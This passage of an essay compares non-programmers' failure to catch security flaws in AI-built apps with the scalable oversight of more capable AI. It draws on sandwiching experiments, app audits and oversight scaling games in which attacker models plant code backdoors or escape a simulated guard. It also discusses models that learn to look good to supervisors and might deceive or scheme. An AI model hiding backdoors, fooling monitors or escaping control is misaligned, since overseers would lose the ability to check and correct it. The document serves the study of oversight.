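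This argument has some merit. Only the therapist knows that the notes are private and that her receptionist may see the calendar but not the notes. A service cannot always determine whether a publicly accessible database holds a leaked client list or a shop's price list. It would be odd to blame Lovable if she chose to publish the notes.

But she made no such choice, and Lovable's position leaves the duty with the person least able to meet it. To correct this, Deng and colleagues want developers of agents to turn the usual unstated requirements, such as having the server check every request, into rules that software can enforce at each stage. They also want agents to check before publication that no secret files are included and no default password remains.

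Testing by the service also costs less per app than individual reviews. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service spends \$2 million on a test that catches leaks like the therapist's and runs it on a million apps. That is \$2 per app, compared with the \$500 she would pay for a review in the earlier example. The service can also learn from seeing the same mistake thousands of times, whereas she will probably build only one booking app in her life.

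It would be sensible for the service to ask the person building the app, in plain language, who may see what, and then make sure the app enforces her answer. Neither can do the other's part. Services currently leave both parts to her and don't reliably tell her that she has a decision to make.

Security professionals mostly recommend expert review or limited use. Crissy Field's researchers say that an easy platform "does not remove the need for an expert review" before an app handles confidential data. Deng and colleagues advise users to treat generated apps as prototypes and not casually expose them to real people, because no configuration they tried removed all the flaws. This cautious advice is correct on present evidence, but it rules out much of what people use these services for, including a booking site that a massage therapist built because she could not afford an expert.

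## What the comparison with overseeing more capable AI supports

Security professionals advise people who cannot program to have an expert review an app before it handles confidential data. If AI systems surpass everyone at the work they do, nobody will be able to follow that advice, because experts will be unable to evaluate the work, just as the therapist could not evaluate the booking app. Her case may therefore indicate how well people would supervise such systems.

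Zhou and colleagues, who had a model question users before an agent built anything, treat vibe coding as a scalable oversight problem and offer their method as a way to keep humans in control as AI improves. Trębacz also presented OpenAI's code reviewer as scalable oversight. Both are fairly hopeful. A more pessimistic argument would be that since vibe coders already publish insecure apps, people will also fail to supervise highly capable AI. Much of the evidence for this argument comes from the 200-app audit and the experiment on silent defects, but neither research team makes it. The argument relies on an analogy, so its strength depends on how similar the two situations are.

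### Non-experts supervise and experts grade

AI researchers can practise overseeing more capable AI before it arrives, using a method called sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed it in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, using the example of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. GPT-3 contained more information about illness than most people know, but by default it imitated a random internet user instead of giving its best advice. Cotra suggested placing such a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable. The less capable group has to get the model to perform as well as the more capable group could, without that group's help.

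*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design with two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they are convinced it is reliable, and then the experts grade the result. In the outer loop, the researchers use the grades to improve the method of supervision and start again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody could grade an AI that surpassed every expert.

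They tried a simplified version, with answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions with and without a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about a roughly 5,000-word story that participants had five minutes to search.

| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
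| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People did much better with the model than without it, and better than the model alone, so their supervision added something. Some asked about each possible answer separately, clearing the conversation in between, to see whether the model contradicted itself. For the story, they asked for quotations and looked them up. A quotation is a good aid because a non-expert can check it directly. For the therapist, the equivalent would be seeing another client's notes in Ben's account.

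These results are more encouraging than those of most experiments on faulty code, probably because the task was easier to supervise. Each question listed four answers, so participants always knew what they had to decide, whereas nobody tells the therapist to consider access to records. The results cover only eight people, because Bowman and colleagues excluded two others who did very well without the model. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which a real supervisor would not, although their accuracy hardly rose during the experiment.

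Even here, confidence was unreliable. When the participants' combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was wrong about one time in five on the exam questions and one time in eight on the story.

### How close the app audits come to a sandwich

The 200-app audit by Deng and colleagues has roughly the same structure. People accepted software from a capable agent, and security experts who had not helped build it graded it afterwards. The audit has advantages over a laboratory study because the builders chose their own projects, spent as long as they liked and put the results on the public internet.

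The audit's findings also fit the definition of misalignment that Bowman and colleagues use. They call a model misaligned if it does a task badly when simply asked but would do it well with a small or moderate intervention. When an agent rebuilt features from the audited apps, merely asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate at which the old flaws returned. By this definition, some of the insecurity comes from misalignment rather than a lack of skill, though the term doesn't imply bad intentions here.

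An audit of finished apps lacks much of what makes sandwiching informative. The builders did not all attempt the same task, so an app with twelve flaws may have had a worse supervisor than an app with two, or it may just have been larger. The project files show which changes the AI made but not what the person tried before accepting them. The audit had no comparison group of apps that experts had supervised from the start, and nobody knows which builders could program. It therefore measures how insecure the published apps were, but not how much a better supervisor would have improved them.

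Zhou and colleagues ran a sandwiching experiment on vibe coding, but mostly with simulated users. They mainly graded requirements documents, because reviewing a whole codebase takes so much expertise and coding errors would have obscured whether the software was what the user wanted.

### Where the two cases are alike

In both cases, approval depends on what the supervisor can see. The therapist accepts an app whose pages work, and developers train models partly on the approval of people who may miss the same kinds of errors as the therapist. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept confident and plausible-sounding false claims from the model. A commenter on Cotra's post thinks such training is by far most likely to fail because models learn to look good to their supervisors without being good. Wen and colleagues' experiment is direct evidence that this can happen, because training on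 shallow approval made wrong programs harder to spot. This is the strongest similarity between the two cases because it holds even when the supervisor is trained, as long as some errors stay out of sight.

Trust also grows with repeated success. Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One examined the AI's work at first but then relaxed: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This habit is older than coding agents and will probably outlast them, since the researchers cite earlier studies in which reliable automation made people monitor machines less closely.

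Relaxing is reasonable if the successes are evidence about the failures that matter. Suppose an AI completes 300 tasks and nobody sees anything go wrong. If visible failures occurred independently in 1% of tasks, the chance of such a clean record would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

The supervisor can therefore be fairly sure that visible failures are rarer than 1%. However long the record grows, it cannot be used to put an upper limit on the rate of hidden failures. This applies to a research laboratory as much as to a booking site.

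People also delegate work before they have good ways to check it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. An organization that has the capacity for oversight can still leave a gap if it doesn't use that capacity, whether to save money or through negligence. In vibe coding, the therapist lacks the skill to check her app, while her app-building service could test for the leak but may not.

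AI companies may be in a similar position. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no literature on extending human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated research would produce. OpenAI's code reviewer, which inspects every internal pull request, could be an exception to the first claim, depending on how formal a protocol has to be. Either way, an AI reviewer that most developers like is not yet a tested method for supervising a system more capable than they are.

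Someone has to judge whether any added checker works. The healthcare operator found that several of her monitors did not monitor what she thought they did. Even the experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to grade its reviewer struggled to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was right. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that AI overseers in general may have hidden biases or weaknesses that a stronger model can exploit. Handing more of the work to AI does not remove the need to judge it. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers letting AI systems do nearly all the work of managing AI risk, including building their successors. For that to go well, the systems must be good enough at the job and not be scheming against people, and people would have to be confident of both before stepping back.

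### Where they differ

The most important difference is that experts can still find the flaws in a vibe-coded app, which makes the comparison too optimistic about overseeing more capable AI. A competent programmer would see the therapist's missing line, and security researchers could arrive at the 91% figure only because they were able to confirm the flaws. People can then warn users, repair the software and learn which checks work. If an AI surpassed all its supervisors, they might discover its mistakes only through the harm they caused, if at all.

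Cotra expects, as a starting assumption, that methods that let non-experts match experts in several fields would have a good chance of continuing to work once there were no experts left to match. This seems reasonable for a method like looking up a quotation, which doesn't depend on how clever the system that supplied it is. It seems less safe for a method that works only because the model makes familiar kinds of errors.

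Most of the flaws in the audit also look like omissions rather than concealment. In about three-quarters of the 1,186 cases, the agent had left a protection out, put it off or left it to the user. Agents were often open about their shortcuts. One app stored secret login tokens in the browser in a standard encoding that anyone can reverse, and a comment beside the code described this as being for a demo, which a system trying to hide the flaw would not have added. If more capable AI systems try to deceive their supervisors, vibe coding is again too optimistic a guide to overseeing them.

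Cotra concedes that her proposal does not directly address an AI that behaves well in training and turns on people later. She thinks researchers would probably encounter smaller instances of such treachery first and could study them. The audit cannot show whether any have occurred in vibe coding. Its researchers classified flaws from the code, comments and change history, and well-hidden sabotage would look the same there as a forgotten check.

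An honest AI could still do a lot of damage by leaving things out. The commenter on Cotra's post compares the supervisor to a business owner who needs a contract but knows no law, or a product designer who cannot program and must rely on an engineer. He thinks people have faced this problem for centuries without solving it well. This may be too pessimistic, since standard clauses and professional duties protect many clients who wouldn't know what to ask for. But those protections exist because other lawyers wrote them and can recognize a bad contract.

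The comparison with vibe coding is also too pessimistic because many users accept risks knowingly. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed knew that not evaluating the AI's work was bad practice, and blamed a lack of discipline. Some of the 182 insecure apps may also belong to people who could have checked them but decided that a hobby project was not worth the time. The supervisors of a very capable AI would presumably have more money and training, and much more to lose. That would help only with checks they knew how to make, and competition could put them under time pressure too.

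Software is also easy to run and test. The therapist's service could copy her app, fill it with pretend clients and attack it a thousand times. Nobody can rerun a company merger or a change in public policy to see whether the AI's advice was good. Cotra makes a related distinction between games such as Go, where the rules determine who won, and "fuzzy" tasks such as health advice, which have no automatic score. An app falls between these. A test can establish that the login page works, but somebody has to decide who should be allowed to read a client's notes before a test can check that the app enforces that decision. People who fail to supervise software even though it is easy to test may do worse with other kinds of work, so this too makes vibe coding an optimistic guide to how well people will oversee more capable AI.

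### What happens as the gap in ability widens

A likeness between two situations does not tell us how quickly supervision gets worse as the supervised system pulls ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with language models on both sides. In each of their games, an attacker tries to get away with something and a guard tries to prevent it. They played many pairs of models against each other and gave every model one Elo rating as a guard and another as an attacker. In this system, which comes from chess, a guard rated $E_G$ beats an attacker rated $E_H$ with probability

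$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play at all, then rise with general ability, and level off when there was nothing more to gain.

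They also considered supervising in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Suppose, with invented ratings, that a new AI is 800 points more able than anything people already trust, and that the game gives guards a 400-point advantage over equally able attackers. If ratings in the game rise one for one with general ability, a guard who takes on the new AI directly is 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each guard is 200 points ahead and succeeds 76% of the time. Every step has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is

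$$0.76^4 \approx 0.33$$

Steps help here because the game favours guards. In their calculations, when attackers have the advantage, a single step appears to be best.

The table gives their estimates for a system 400 points more capable than the first guard, with the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debating models is right | 51.7% |
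| Mafia | Help a group to identify the enemy among its members | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best of the four games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In all four, the estimated chance of success generally fell as the capability gap grew.

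Backdoor Code is the game closest to vibe coding. The attacker must alter a program so that it still passes its original tests but gives a wrong result on an input the attacker has chosen, in effect a deliberate silent defect. Greater ability helped attackers more than guards. However, abler attackers did better mainly because more of their altered programs worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the guard than those of weaker models. The estimate of 10% also fits poorly with the results of the games, in which even the strongest attackers succeeded not much more than half the time against the weakest guards. The estimate comes from lines fitted to the ratings and is less certain than its stated precision suggests.

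These results predict only part of what happens among people. A weaker supervisor should catch less, and in the experiment with silent defects, beginners fixed fewer defects than advanced programmers. That difference equals about 330 points on the Elo scale. But both groups were very small, and in the study of assertions, experienced programmers judged no more accurately than others.

The results do not predict what has happened as coding agents have improved. A stronger model is more dangerous in Backdoor Code because it is trying to cause harm. Ordinary agents are trying to finish the job, and the share of their working code that is secure has risen across the Anthropic models Endor Labs tested. The gap in ability between the therapist and her agent can be wider than it was a year ago, and she can still receive a safer app.

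She may also be on the flat part of the curve. Until she learns that people can send requests directly to a server, being slightly cleverer or more careful will not help her find the leak, and a more capable agent can hardly make her worse at it. Engels and colleagues leave such flat regions out of their main analysis of steps. They also removed all comments from the programs before the guards saw them, though real agents sometimes write their shortcuts down. Their work is therefore more relevant to a future AI that deceives its supervisors than to current vibe coding, and it includes no human guards, whose results could connect the two cases.

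### A study that would settle more

An experiment could supply evidence that the audits lack. Programmers and non-programmers would use the same coding agent to build the same few apps, including one that stores private records. Researchers would randomly assign the non-programmers to work with or without aids, and the programmers to work with or without access to the code.

| Group | How they work | What the group would help to show |
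|---|---|---|
| Non-programmers | As they normally would | How much unaided supervision achieves |
| Non-programmers with aids | With plain questions about who may see what, and demonstrations of attacks on a private copy | Whether aids make up for missing knowledge |
| Programmers who may not open the code | By testing and giving instructions | Whether knowledge helps without reading |
| Programmers who may read everything | As they would for a client | How close the other groups come to expert supervision |

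The researchers would save the first complete version of each app as well as the one its builder finally approved. If the first version has $F_1$ flaws and the approved version has $F_2$, supervision has removed the share

$$S = \frac{F_1-F_2}{F_1}$$

This separates the supervisor's contribution from the agent's luck on the first attempt. The share would be negative if the supervisor's requests added more flaws than they removed.

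The researchers would also record what each person tried before approving the app. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, while those who missed it spent 43%. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish the two groups. The researchers may therefore only need to log actions and pauses, and ask people why they stopped checking. The answers would help to separate those who accepted a risk from those who did not know about it.

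Security experts would then audit every app without knowing which group built it. The apps would include a few with planted flaws, to show how often the experts miss them.

To record later harm, the researchers could leave the apps online for a year with records of invented clients, each with an email address that appears nowhere else. A message to one of those addresses would suggest that somebody had copied the records. Using real clients would make the study more realistic, but the researchers would have to fix any leak they found, so they could no longer observe what it led to.

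The study would have to be larger than the experiments so far. If an aid halved the 64% rate of broken access control found in the 200-app audit, a comparison with about 35 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the aid lowered the rate by only ten percentage points, each group would need about 375 people for the same chance.

For the results to bear on more capable AI, the researchers would need to repeat the tasks with weaker and stronger agents and see whether $S$ falls as the gap widens. They would also need to test aids that don't rely on experts, since Cotra wants experts and their data kept entirely out of the training process. An access test written by security engineers might be the best help the therapist could get, but its success would only show that non-experts can supervise with experts' help, which wouldn't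 be enough for an AI beyond all experts. A fairer test would use an aid that the non-experts could put together themselves, for instance by asking a second AI to look for ways the app could harm its users and demonstrate each one to the non-experts.
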